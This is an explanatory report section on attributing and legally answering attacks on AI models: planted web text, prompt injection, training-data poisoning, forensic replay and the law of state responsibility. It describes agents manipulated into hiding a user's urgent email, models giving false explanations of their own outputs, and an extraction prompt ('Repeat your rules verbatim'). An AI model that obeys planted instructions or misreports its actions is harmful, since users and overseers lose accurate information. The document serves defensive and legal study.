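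Publication can also expose an informant or reveal that an agency is intercepting messages. Operators can use the report to learn what to change, and imitators can use it to learn what to copy. DFRLab published the advertising code that connected TigerWeb to the older news sites. A matching code on a new site would now be weaker evidence against TigerWeb, because a rival could have learned from the report that the code mattered and put it there on purpose.

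Governments sometimes decide that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the drawbacks. After the nerve agent attack on Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England in March 2018, the British government took six months to publish findings that named two GRU officers. Smith and colleagues cite this as an extreme case in which the threat was serious enough to justify a detailed public attribution.

One proposal for ordinary cases is to let vetted researchers query sensitive data in secure settings, and to state in public reports when a conclusion relies on secret evidence. The public would still have to trust the evidence it can't see, and a government accusing a rival state has an interest in being believed. The researchers would be a more useful check if they were free to disagree publicly.

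## What changes when the target is a machine?

Smith and colleagues built their framework for campaigns aimed at people, and Lin's vocabulary comes from computer intrusions. An attack on a language model resembles both, because it works through the meaning of words, as a lie does, and changes what software does, as an intrusion does.

Someone who wants the ferry company from the previous section to lose passengers could spread a rumour among travellers that it hides accidents, break into its booking system and cancel reservations, or plant web pages so that AI assistants warn travellers away. The last column of the table compares attribution in the third case with the other two.

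| | Deceiving travellers | Breaking into the booking system | Deceiving an assistant | Attribution when an assistant is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the cause | Nobody can make a traveller forget the rumour | Engineers can rerun malicious software on a copy | Engineers can rerun the request without the page | Easier than with people |
| Showing intent | The rumour may be a sincere opinion | Breaking in suggests intent | Hidden instructions suggest intent | Easier, if the text is hidden |
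| Identifying the audience | People | None | People, search engines or models | Harder |
| Noticing the attack | The rumour circulates in public | Bookings disappear | Each traveller sees one plausible answer | Harder |
| Ruling out accident | People also make mistakes | Malicious software rarely appears by chance | Models often make errors unprompted | Harder than with intrusions |
| Finding records | Posts and accounts | Logins, network traffic, altered files | Records of publication only | Harder than with intrusions |
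| Time until discovery | Often days | Hours to months | Months or more, if the text entered training data | Harder |
| Number of victims | Grows as people repeat the rumour | Usually one network | Every assistant that reads the page | Harder or easier |
| The victim's account | Fallible testimony | Logs | A fluent explanation that may be false | Harder |

### Running the same request again

Persuasion researchers show a message to one group and withhold it from another. This measures the average effect but cannot establish whether the message changed a particular person's mind. A model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one run to the next if engineers also reset any stored memory, so they can ask it the same question repeatedly, with and without the suspect page.

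Investigators need many runs because assistants usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose an assistant warns against a ferry in 70 of 100 runs with a suspect web page and in 5 of 100 without it. If the page never makes a warning less likely, 65 of every 70 warnings given with the page depend on it, so investigators can be about 93% sure that it caused the warning one traveller received.

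The traceback methods described earlier rely on this advantage, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) extends it to agents by rerunning a failed task from one altered step and measuring how the outcomes shift. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone reading the log of a finished task cannot separate what caused the failure from what merely happened before it. They want engineers instead to restore a saved state of the agent and its surroundings, change only the suspect item, and let the agent continue.

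Restoring that state is hard because the saved copy can leave out something that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed script in place of a model. They restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

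An investigator should therefore rerun the incident with nothing changed and compare the rerun with the log before removing anything. Comparing only the results isn't enough, because the final scores in this experiment were the same even when the runs differed.

The company that runs the assistant may also rent its model from a developer who updates it without notice, which can make reruns unreliable. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla et al., 2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, recommends making no causal claim in that case.

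### Text that only software can read

A rumour has to be visible to work on people. Someone who uses white text to tell AI systems to steer travellers away from a ferry evidently expects software to read it and does not want people to see it. Investigators of ordinary propaganda rarely get such direct evidence of intent.

Concealment alone is weaker evidence, because most web pages contain text that browsers do not display, such as image descriptions for blind people's screen readers. A hidden order to recommend a rival company is more suspicious, because an honest site has hardly any reason to include one.

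An instruction to a machine doesn't prove a wish to do harm, as the web scans showed. Hershkovitz mentions Nightshade, a tool artists use to alter their own pictures to resist unauthorised scraping. People barely notice the changes, but a model trained on the pictures learns the wrong things. The artist intends to affect a machine, but does so to defend against copying.

Hidden text also doesn't show who planted it, since anyone able to edit the page could have added it. Investigators lose the evidence that hidden text provides when the planted text is an ordinary false sentence in plain view. Whoever wrote a visible claim about ferry accidents may have wanted to reach travellers, rank highly in search results, influence AI systems, or do all three. Investigators faced the same uncertainty about the Pravda network.

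A fact-check can also fail when people and machines rely on the same source. Hershkovitz points out that human analysts and AI systems both draw on resources such as Wikipedia. If someone plants the ferry claim there, an analyst who checks the assistant's answer against Wikipedia will find that the two agree.

### Attacks that nobody notices

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Hershkovitz describes how users fed it racist and inflammatory messages, and within 16 hours of its launch it was denying the Holocaust. Tay posted in public, so the failure was obvious. Most assistants now answer one person at a time, so a traveller who takes a different ferry on an assistant's advice may never learn that the advice was false.

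Attackers can also hide what an agent has done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models released by 2025. Contestants usually had to make the model take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. In one scenario, an assistant checks a user's email for anything urgent. A planted message makes it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

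Contestants succeeded at least occasionally against every model. They had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Agents often keep a history of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues think such histories are too long and complex for most users to inspect.

Even when a user notices a false answer, it may look like an ordinary mistake. In the Atlantic Council report *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) expects this problem in military systems, which can be so complex that foreign interference is hard to distinguish from an accident. Routine testing may not reveal poisoning because, according to Hershkovitz, effective attacks leave a model's accuracy on clean test data within about 1% of its original level.

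An intruder in the booking system leaves traces such as logins, network traffic and altered files. Someone who plants a page never touches the assistant's computers, so the security logs on those computers show nothing unusual. Sardianos and colleagues explain that conventional forensic tools trace an intrusion through operations such as a program opening a file or starting another program. A planted page leaves no such trace because the computer performs the same operations when the assistant reads a genuine page. Investigators have to rely on logs of what the assistant read and on the records of whoever hosted the page.

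Those records may be gone by the time anyone looks for them. A page published in January might enter a web archive in March, a training run in June and a new model in October, and it might be the following February before anyone asks that model about the ferry. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. Sardianos and colleagues consider that short, given how long intruders go undetected and lawsuits last. They suggest keeping hashes of the logs for years, even after deleting the contents, so that investigators can authenticate any copy that survives.

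Delay also weakens evidence about motive. Hershkovitz warns that an attacker could plant material long before a crisis and leave it dormant until then. Investigators often ask who stood to gain when an attack took effect, but the relevant date may be a year or more earlier, when someone published the text.

One planted page can reach many systems at once, which makes attribution harder in some ways and easier in others. The victims are customers of different companies, and each company sees only its own part of the attack. A traveller who compares two assistants may also take their agreement as confirmation when both relied on the same page. But if the companies pooled their logs, they could compare the assistants that fetched the page with those that did not. If only the first group warned against the ferry, that would be good evidence that the page caused the warnings.

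Within one organisation, a planted text can mislead several agents that do the same job. Suppose a travel agency has three AI agents, any of which can cancel a ferry booking, and all three read a shared set of notes that someone has tampered with. If investigators suppress one agent and run the events again, another cancels the booking, so no single agent seems to have caused the cancellation. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect attribution laundering, and propose a number to detect it:

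ρ = [v(all) − Σ v(a)] / v(all)

Here v(all) is how far the probability of harm falls when investigators suppress all the agents, and v(a) is how far it falls when they suppress only agent a. In the travel agency, v(all) is 1 and each v(a) is 0, so ρ is 1. If the agents worked in sequence and the cancellation needed all three, each v(a) would be 1 and ρ would be −2. A value near 1 means the agents caused the harm as a group. That alone isn't a sign of deceit, because companies also run interchangeable agents for reliability. Nobody has yet calibrated the measure on real incidents.

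### Asking the model why

The victim of a telephone scam may misremember details but can describe the caller and the conversation. An assistant asked why it warned against the ferry will also give an explanation, but that explanation is weak evidence of the cause. Microsoft advises users who see a suspicious recommendation to ask the assistant for an explanation and references. The references are useful because the user can check them.

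*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a basic reason to doubt a model's explanation of its answer. The model generates the explanation through the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process. The model may cite the ferry's safety record because that is a plausible reason for a warning, whether or not a planted page caused the warning.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's explanations by making one change to a question. In its example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wanted to be helpful. Adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take the credit. An accurate explanation would mention the added word, since nothing else in the question changed.

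They then calculated the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A score of 1 means the explanations mentioned exactly the insertions that mattered, and 0 means there was no relationship. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, scored near 0 at first. After training that rewarded accurate disclosure, the best score was 0.66 on familiar kinds of question and 0.69 on unfamiliar ones. A model could score 0.66 by mentioning 83 of every 100 insertions that mattered and 17 of every 100 that did not.

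Explanations may therefore become more useful as evidence. But training on randomly inserted words carried over only weakly, and in only one of the models, to insertions that expressed the user's opinion. None of these insertions was meant to deceive the model about its own reasons, but an attacker has a strong incentive to do this. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a compromised model may invent plausible explanations for harmful actions. An attacker can also plant text that tells the model not to mention it, as Wang and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

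Sardianos and colleagues treat a model's explanations as "artifacts requiring explanation, not testimony". The record an agent works from may also be unreliable. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders can falsify an agent's record of who said what.

The alternative is a log that the agent can't alter. The HANSARD design has separate software record each time an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. The software numbers the entries, so a deleted entry leaves a gap. The design also sets the evidence required for each kind of claim. Investigators with one complete, sealed log may describe what happened, but they need reruns to claim a cause, and matching records from independent organisations to name a responsible party. Sardianos and colleagues have not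 built the system, and they don't know whether companies could afford to record and rerun so much.

### Measuring harm without an audience

Analysts often judge an influence campaign by its reach and engagement, meaning how many people saw the material and how many shared or commented on it. These measures miss the people harmed by a campaign aimed at machines, who see only the machines' answers. The little-visited US site of the Pravda network was a failure by these measures.

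The number of additional false answers that a planted page causes would be a better measure:

additional false answers = N × r × (p₁ − p₀)

N is the number of relevant questions people ask, r is the share of those questions for which the assistant retrieves the page, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of a false answer with and without the page. Suppose an assistant receives 50,000 questions a month about Baltic ferries and retrieves the planted page for 2% of them. If the false warning appears 70% of the time with the page and 5% without it, the page causes 650 additional warnings a month, though it might have had only 40 human visitors in that time.

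Outsiders can estimate p₁ and p₀ by running tests, but only the assistant's operator knows N and r. A researcher can therefore show that a page can mislead an assistant without knowing how many people it has misled. The baseline p₀ is also essential, but the audits of the Pravda network did not measure it.

A false answer may also have no consequences if the traveller ignores it or was not planning to take the ferry. For agents, investigators could count wrongful payments or cancellations instead. Hershkovitz similarly notes that an attack that succeeds 95% of the time in the laboratory can still fail in practice if it does not influence the target's decisions.

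This calculation does not work for text that enters training data, because there are no retrievals to count. Researchers can instead measure exposure by counting the copies in web archives and the trusted pages that link to the source. Hershkovitz reports more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. But DFRLab's memorisation tests showed that exposure is a poor guide to effect. Retraining a model without the material would measure the effect directly, but this is affordable only for small models. Governments that want to match their response to the harm will therefore often have to work with indirect estimates.

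### Is the vulnerability new?

Kunertova argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities that are new in kind compared with existing cyber risks. Attackers can corrupt data, steal software or damage hardware, as they could before, and familiar precautions such as good computer security and backup power still help. But interference does more damage when commanders rely on AI to understand a battle and make decisions. The experts Kunertova consulted thought people were the most vulnerable part of these systems, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power.

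The history of the web supports this view. Hershkovitz notes that long before language models existed, people ran biased editing campaigns on Wikipedia and built networks of linked sites to manipulate search rankings. Microsoft compares the promotional prompts it found to search engine poisoning and adware. Like a language model, a search engine can be misled by outsiders who haven't broken into it.

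The best argument on the other side is that language models have no boundary between instructions and data. Choi and colleagues contrast this with traditional software, which strictly separates the two. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command, but a language model interprets everything it reads together.

People, like language models, have no boundary between instructions and data. A clerk who receives a forged letter from a manager may carry out the instructions in it, and fraud of this kind is very old. A language model shares this weakness but is also software, so one forged letter can mislead thousands of copies of it, and investigators can later show the same letter to another copy. The weakness is familiar, but the evidence it leaves differs from that of either fraud or hacking, so whether it counts as a new kind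 of vulnerability depends on the basis for comparison.

Kunertova's claim is also narrower than the general question because it compares military AI with cyber risks. It applies to an attacker who hacks into a military network to corrupt a targeting model's data. Even there, in the report's most dangerous future scenario, rapid adoption creates new vulnerabilities when people lose control over decisions.

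The claim fits less well when someone publishes false pages about a ferry company and waits for assistants to read them, because that requires no break-in. A law against unauthorised access would cover the attack on the targeting model but might not cover the ferry pages.

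## When can a person, a company or a state be held legally responsible?

Identifying the author of a planted page does not show that the author broke any law. Laws on fraud and false advertising may cover a page that computer crime law does not.

### Planted text and computer crime law

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated access as a gate that is either open or closed to a given person. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* applies that test to hidden text on a web page. The attacker passes through no gate, because the text is on the attacker's own site, and the AI agent that reads it passes only through gates its user has opened. The attack can therefore succeed without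 anyone exceeding their authorised access.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a court recently held, similarly, that on the facts before it the user, rather than the AI tool, "accesses" a website, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. On that reasoning, the furniture maker accessed the trade directory, and the fraudster did not access anything. But a prosecutor could use the same reasoning against someone who hijacks an agent. If the person directing a tool is the one who gains access, then an attacker whose hidden text makes an agent open its user's mailbox has arguably accessed the mailbox.

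Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that some prompt injection is already unauthorised access. He compares typing prompts to get past a model's content restrictions to SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers illegal. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues instead that getting round a filter on a model one may lawfully use is misuse rather than hacking. Even if Kilovaty is right, the comparison is weaker for instructions hidden in web pages, because an SQL injector attacks someone else's website, while someone who hides an instruction may write only on their own.

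Another CFAA offence fits planted text better because it does not require access. It covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Khanna doubts that ordinary language counts, though the word "information" seems broad enough. Khanna also asks whether an author causes what an agent decides to do. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, cites the 1991 *Morris* case, in which an appeals court upheld a conviction over a self-replicating program that spread without further direction from its creator. An agent's autonomy may therefore not protect the attacker. But the *Morris* program followed its code, while models do not follow most injected instructions, so prosecutors would probably need to run the agent repeatedly with and without the text to show causation.

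They would also have to prove damage, which the statute defines as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An agent that ran the file-deleting command Sewani found would cause damage. The Orrin listing cost the furniture maker money but did not harm its computers. Poisoned training data is harder to classify. A backdoor arguably impairs a model's integrity, but the developer chose to collect the page that introduced it.

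Fraud law suits the Orrin case better. Someone lied to obtain a deposit, and the lie reached a human buyer through software. When an agent pays without consulting anyone, as four models did in Zscaler's tests, a defendant could argue that no person was deceived. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, however, a false representation can count when someone submits it to a system that responds to communications, with or without human intervention.

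According to Ballard Spahr, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order cannot widen the offence, so it does not settle whether planting text to manipulate an AI system is illegal.

Khanna would amend the CFAA so that "exceeds authorized access" includes making an authorised system act outside its user's objectives. That would cover the hijacked mailbox, but it could also cover people few would want to prosecute, such as job applicants who hide text in their résumés for AI screening software. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, cite a study that found such text in about 1% of nearly 200,000 résumés. More than nine-tenths of the insertions were invented skills or experience, and the rest were instructions. An amendment would need a threshold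 of harm to keep such minor cases out of the criminal courts.

Khanna also wants companies that deploy agents to owe a duty of reasonable care, and cites a 2003 settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission and the clothing company Guess over its failure to protect customers against SQL injection. Such a duty would give victims someone to sue even when investigators never identify the attacker.

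### Penalties and lawsuits so far

Khanna, Bush and Gray cite no criminal prosecution for planting text on a web page. *AI投毒产业链揭秘* (楼下便利店, 2026), a post from a self-published account, mentions a Shanghai police case over AI rumours about a carmaker, but that may mean only that AI wrote the rumours. The clearest penalties have come from courts protecting their own proceedings and from a market regulator.

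A Brazilian court fined lawyers who hid an instruction in their petition about R$84,000 ($16,000), a tenth of the amount in dispute, and referred them to the bar association. Bush and Gray report that the court considered the lawyers in breach of their duty as soon as they inserted the command, whether or not it worked. In Connecticut, Judge Walter Spader sanctioned a litigant for hidden white text even though the courts did not use AI to review filings, so no software could have obeyed it. He wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt", according to *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026). Neither court had to establish that the text changed an output. But litigants owe a court duties of candour and good faith that someone who writes a web page does not owe to the AI systems that read it.

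Only one of the lawsuits that Bush and Gray discuss is directly about prompt injection. The medical information company OpenEvidence accused its competitor Doximity of extracting trade secrets with prompts such as "Repeat your rules verbatim". Doximity replied that information anyone could get by asking was not secret. OpenEvidence then dropped the trade secret claim and refocused the case on unauthorised access and business torts, and the court paused the case for mediation. Bush and Gray still think trade secret law could cover such extraction, because a method can be improper without being illegal. In 1970, for example, an appeals court ruled against people who had photographed a half-built chemical plant from public airspace.

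China has gone further against poisoning for profit. In March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV exposed firms that sell "generative engine optimisation" (GEO), which tailors online content so that AI answers favour a client. *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链* (陈, 2026) describes CCTV's test, in which someone in the industry invented a smart bracelet called Apollo9 and used GEO software to write and publish articles about it. Two hours after the first articles appeared, a chatbot repeated their claims, including "quantum entanglement sensing". After 11 more articles over three days, two chatbots recommended the bracelet to people who asked for a health bracelet.

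Shen Cheng, a lawyer quoted in the same article, said Chinese law did not specify whether feeding content to AI systems counted as advertising, but thought poisoning firms could still be liable to misled consumers, and to AI companies for unfair competition. In October, Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small GEO firm 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for inventing rankings in bulk, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”* (2026). DoNews' *深圳一GEO服务商因编造虚假排名被罚5万元* (2026), an automatically generated brief, says the regulator relied on existing rules against false advertising and unfair competition, and mentions a similar case in Beijing. These rules apply to the falsehood itself, so they avoid the problem of access.

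The lawyer Zhang Yanlai, quoted in 董's *大模型被“投毒”之后* (2026), places primary responsibility on the merchant who knowingly pays for false promotion. The firm that plants the promotion may share that liability or commit an offence of its own. Zhang would usually excuse an AI platform that collected the text unknowingly and removed it promptly after a complaint. But a platform that ignored warning signs, such as a sudden surge of articles about one unknown product, would be liable for the additional harm. By this reasoning, an AI company's legal position could depend on whether it monitors its sources for signs of poisoning.

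### Artists who poison their own pictures

Nightshade is a hard case because the artists who use it against scraping intend to affect other people's models. They knowingly publish files that will impair a model trained on enough of them, which resembles the CFAA's damage offence. But the artists do not send the files to anyone. A developer's crawler copies them, and the developer can avoid the harm by leaving the pictures alone. People are also generally free to alter their own work.

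The best argument against the artist is that the harm may fall on people who did nothing wrong, such as a designer who later uses the model. Similarly, landowners may lock their gates but are often liable for traps that injure trespassers. The scraping may also be lawful, since EU copyright law generally lets developers copy accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. The artist may therefore be sabotaging a lawful use unless they have reserved the right, in which case they are resisting infringement.

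A court would also have reason to consider where the artist put the pictures and what the artist told people about them. Posting them on a personal site with a warning is easy to defend. Selling them to a training library as unaltered looks like fraud, and secretly altering other people's pictures in a shared archive is ordinary sabotage. A court could not distinguish these cases by traceback alone.

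### When a contractor's work counts as the state's

A state is responsible for an act under international law only if the act counts as its own and breaches an obligation it owes. The 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out when an act counts as a state's own. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by European and Chinese lawyers, distinguishes this legal attribution from the technical work of finding an operation's source and the political act of blaming a government. A state cannot lawfully take countermeasures on the basis of political blame alone.

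Suppose a government pays the contractor in the ferry example to flood the web with pages calling a neighbouring country's ferries unsafe. Four of the articles could treat the contractor's publishing of these pages as the government's own act.

| Article | Test | The government is responsible if | The government is not responsible if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: state organs | The body is part of the state or completely dependent on it | A ministry set up the firm and makes all its decisions | The firm runs itself and has other clients |
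| 5: delegated authority | The law empowers the body to exercise governmental authority, and it is doing so | A statute gives the firm a role in national information operations, and it publishes the pages in that role | The firm has an ordinary marketing contract |
| 8: instructions, direction or control | The body acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Officials commission these pages | Officials fund or praise the firm without ordering the pages |
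| 11: adoption | The state acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own | The head of government declares the campaign to be the state's work | A minister calls the authors patriots |

The differences matter most when the contractor exceeds its orders. Suppose officials asked only for articles, but the contractor added hidden instructions telling AI agents to cancel ferry bookings. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs and for bodies with delegated authority even when they disobey orders, provided they act in an official capacity. Under Article 8, it is not responsible for what a private firm does beyond its instructions. A government that wants to avoid responsibility therefore has a reason to hire private firms and keep their instructions narrow.

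The scope of Article 5 is uncertain because international law has no settled definition of governmental authority. Chen and colleagues give the example of internet providers that are legally required to carry out surveillance. Publishing web pages probably falls outside the article, because any marketing agency can do it. But the London think tank Chatham House notes an argument that the article covers the Russian organisations that tried to influence the 2016 US presidential election, because their activities were systematic and widespread.

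Lawyers disagree most about "control" in Article 8. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) requires effective control, meaning that the state controls the specific operation from start to finish and could prevent it from succeeding. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of overall control, under which a state is responsible for an organised armed group if it supports the group and helps plan its activities. Some scholars prefer the looser test for cyber operations because states often work through informal proxies. Chen and colleagues think it too early to say that the law has changed. The looser test also applies to organised armed groups, and a web publishing firm is not one.

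A state's money, tools, shelter and encouragement are not enough to make it responsible under Article 8. Smith and colleagues found that Russia's role in the corruption campaign lay between shaping and coordinating, so it would probably not meet the effective control test. The public evidence on TigerWeb is further from meeting that test because it does not identify a client.

Adoption under Article 11 has to be explicit and come from the highest level of government. In 2017 Vladimir Putin acknowledged that patriotic hackers might have interfered in US elections, but Chatham House thinks such a remark would not be enough. Chen and colleagues report a suggestion that a state could also adopt an operation by using its own cyber capabilities to protect it. For example, if the government's engineers defended the contractor's servers against a takedown, the victim could argue that the government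 had adopted the campaign.

### How much proof a state needs

International courts have no uniform standard of proof. Chen and colleagues list four, from strictest to loosest:

1. Beyond reasonable doubt: the evidence leaves no room for rational doubt.
2. Clear and convincing evidence: the claim is highly probable.
3. Preponderance of the evidence: the evidence for the claim outweighs the evidence against it.
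4. Prima facie evidence: the evidence is enough unless the other side rebuts it.

In the Orrin example, the probability that the marketing agency was responsible was 68%, and the probability that the suspected client had directed it was 41%. If preponderance means more likely than not, only the case against the agency meets that standard. Neither case would come close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

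The ICJ has sometimes required near certainty. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), it let Britain use circumstantial evidence to prove that Albania knew about mines in its waters, but accepted the claim only because the evidence left "no room for reasonable doubt", according to Opinio Juris' *Error 404 Responsibility Not Found*.

Few disputes over planted text are likely to reach a court, so a government usually has to judge its own evidence before taking countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another state stop a breach). Jeremy Davis, in a paper summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It*, argues that the law in effect requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for countermeasures. A state that takes them against the wrong country has itself broken international law, and the law does not excuse the mistake. Yet a state that uses military force in self-defence needs only to act reasonably,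 and the law accepts some errors. Davis thinks countermeasures should require less proof than self-defence, and proposes a preponderance standard for the former and clear and convincing evidence for the latter.

The legal premise has substantial support. According to CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre, the rule on mistaken countermeasures was backed by a majority of the experts who drafted the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. But the rule does not necessarily set a standard of proof. The European lawyers in Chen's group say that international law sets no such standard outside court proceedings, and that a state acting alone takes the risk of being wrong. On this view, a state that acts with 70% certainty and turns out to be right has broken no law, though it would have if proof beyond reasonable doubt were required. The Chinese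 lawyers think a state must reach some threshold of certainty before it acts, but they are unsure whether anyone can define it.

Davis's proposal would also make it easier to act against innocent states. When the ferry investigators allowed for an imitator, the contractor's probability of guilt was 60%, which satisfies a preponderance standard. If governments acted whenever they were 60% sure, and their estimates were accurate, four in ten countermeasures would hit the wrong target. If the investigators were also 70% sure that the government had directed the contractor, the probability that the contractor was guilty and acted on the state's direction would be 42%, too low to justify countermeasures against the state even under Davis's standard.

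In CCDCOE's *Scenario 21*, one state attacks another and plants evidence against a third, and the victim retaliates against the third. The legal question is whether the victim's honest mistake can reduce its responsibility. If the mistake cannot, a victim deceived by a false flag has broken the law. If it can, the innocent third state may have no claim to compensation for the harm it suffers.

Governments have been vague about how much proof attribution requires. Germany speaks of a "sufficient level of confidence" and Estonia of reasonable rather than absolute certainty, while Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard. Chen and colleagues describe the prevailing view as a sliding scale, in which more severe responses require stronger proof. Davis agrees with this principle, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about who should bear the consequences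 of a reasonable mistake.

A victim government may also get its evidence illegally, for example by hacking the contractor's email to learn who paid the contractor. The Chinese lawyers argue that good faith rules out such evidence and that responses based on it are unlawful. The European lawyers think the state can rely on it if the attribution is correct, but must answer separately for the hacking. The ICJ took a similar approach in *Corfu Channel*, where it condemned how Britain collected its evidence but still used the evidence.

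### Which rule would poisoning breach?

Even conclusive proof that a state ordered the ferry pages would not make them unlawful. According to Chatham House, no state publicly attributing a cyber operation has yet explicitly said that the operation breached international law. Some governments lack the evidence, some fear retaliation, and some want to keep the rules vague because they run such operations themselves.

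Sovereignty is the rule that lawyers discuss most. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Kurosaki (2026) sorts states into three camps. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to computer systems on a state's territory violates its sovereignty. Most Western states, and the Tallinn Manual, require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with governmental functions for a violation. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States avoids taking a position.

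Kurosaki argues that only the first position protects the training of AI models. Poisoned data causes no physical damage. A backdoor may count as a loss of functionality, but the victim can't prove this until the trigger appears, perhaps years later. It is just as hard to trace a harm to government functions back to the poisoning. Britain relies instead on the rule against intervention, which bans coercion, but secretly altering training data does not force a government to change its policy. Without a breach, the victim has no right to take countermeasures. It can still respond with lawful measures such as sanctions, or plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril.

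Kurosaki's account is convincing when a state breaks into a developer's systems, but much less helpful for methods that need no break-in. Kurosaki's evidence that poisoning is practical includes the $60 scheme that Carlini and colleagues described, which relies on buying expired domains, something anyone may do. A state that bought those domains, or published millions of articles and waited for crawlers, would not gain unauthorised access to anything, so even the African Union's position would not clearly prohibit either method.

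The rule against intervention might apply to some of these cases. Chatham House thinks a large disinformation campaign could violate it in certain circumstances, for example by discouraging vaccination during a pandemic. A statement in the Cyber Policy Portal quotes a US Defense Department lawyer's view that interfering with another country's ability to hold an election would be a clear violation. Planted pages that made AI assistants tell voters the wrong polling date would come close to such interference, but pages that made assistants describe a candidate unfavourably would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary foreign propaganda.

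Poisoning could amount to a use of force only if its effects were serious enough. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, writes that operations causing physical harm can qualify, and that a growing number of states would include non-physical harm of comparable severity. Buchan thinks operations that modify or delete data can also qualify. The ferry pages would not meet the threshold, but poisoning a military targeting system so that it bombed a hospital might. Buchan lists data poisoning among the reasons an AI system might attack something its operators never intended to hit, which raises the question of whether the state that deployed the system has also used force.

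A host state could be held responsible for failing to exercise due diligence, even without proof that it controlled the contractor. Under a norm that UN experts agreed in 2015, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Most states that have published a position treat this as binding, according to Chatham House, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not. The norm covers only internationally wrongful acts, so it may not require a state to stop a contractor whose web pages breach no international rule.

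The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, defines foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour. The EU could still sanction TigerWeb, because freezing a company's assets under EU law does not require a finding that Russia broke international law.

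## What would justify a joint response, and what thresholds have been proposed?

Governments can respond jointly by imposing sanctions, warning each other about planted text, naming the people behind it, taking countermeasures or, in the gravest cases, using force.

### Five responses and what they require

| Joint response | Evidence it requires | Harm it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing indicators and blocking sources | A link between the text and a site, account or template, without a named culprit | None, because a risk is enough |
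| Public naming | No legal minimum | None in law |
| Sanctions | An identified person or organisation | Conduct of a kind that a sanctions law covers |
| Collective countermeasures | Attribution to a state | A breach of international law, probably of a rule that protects all states |
| Collective self-defence | Attribution of an armed attack, and the victim's request for help | Effects comparable to those of a grave use of military force |

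An indicator is a detail that helps others recognise an operation, such as a domain, a wallet address or a sentence that recurs on planted pages. The EEAS records its incidents in STIX, a standard format for exchanging data about cyber threats, so that its partners' software can read them. An AI company that receives a list of suspect domains can drop them from its search results and its next training set, and restore a site to its results if the list was wrong. A mistaken warning does little harm, which is why the ferry investigators could send one privately at 20% confidence but needed 80% for a public accusation.

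A joint accusation carries more political weight than a single government's, but international law treats the two alike. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, a legal analysis of a hypothetical cyberattack, classifies such accusations as unfriendly but lawful.

EU sanctions require unanimous agreement among member states. By March 2026, according to the EEAS, the EU had listed about 150 people and organisations for information manipulation under its sanctions over Ukraine's territorial integrity, and more than 50 under those for Russia's destabilising activities. The Council does not have to show that anybody believed the material. *The Countermeasures of Others* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2024) points out that many sanctions are probably lawful in themselves, so states that impose them together are not necessarily taking countermeasures. According to CCDCOE, asset freezes must still respect human rights and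 any investment treaties between the countries.

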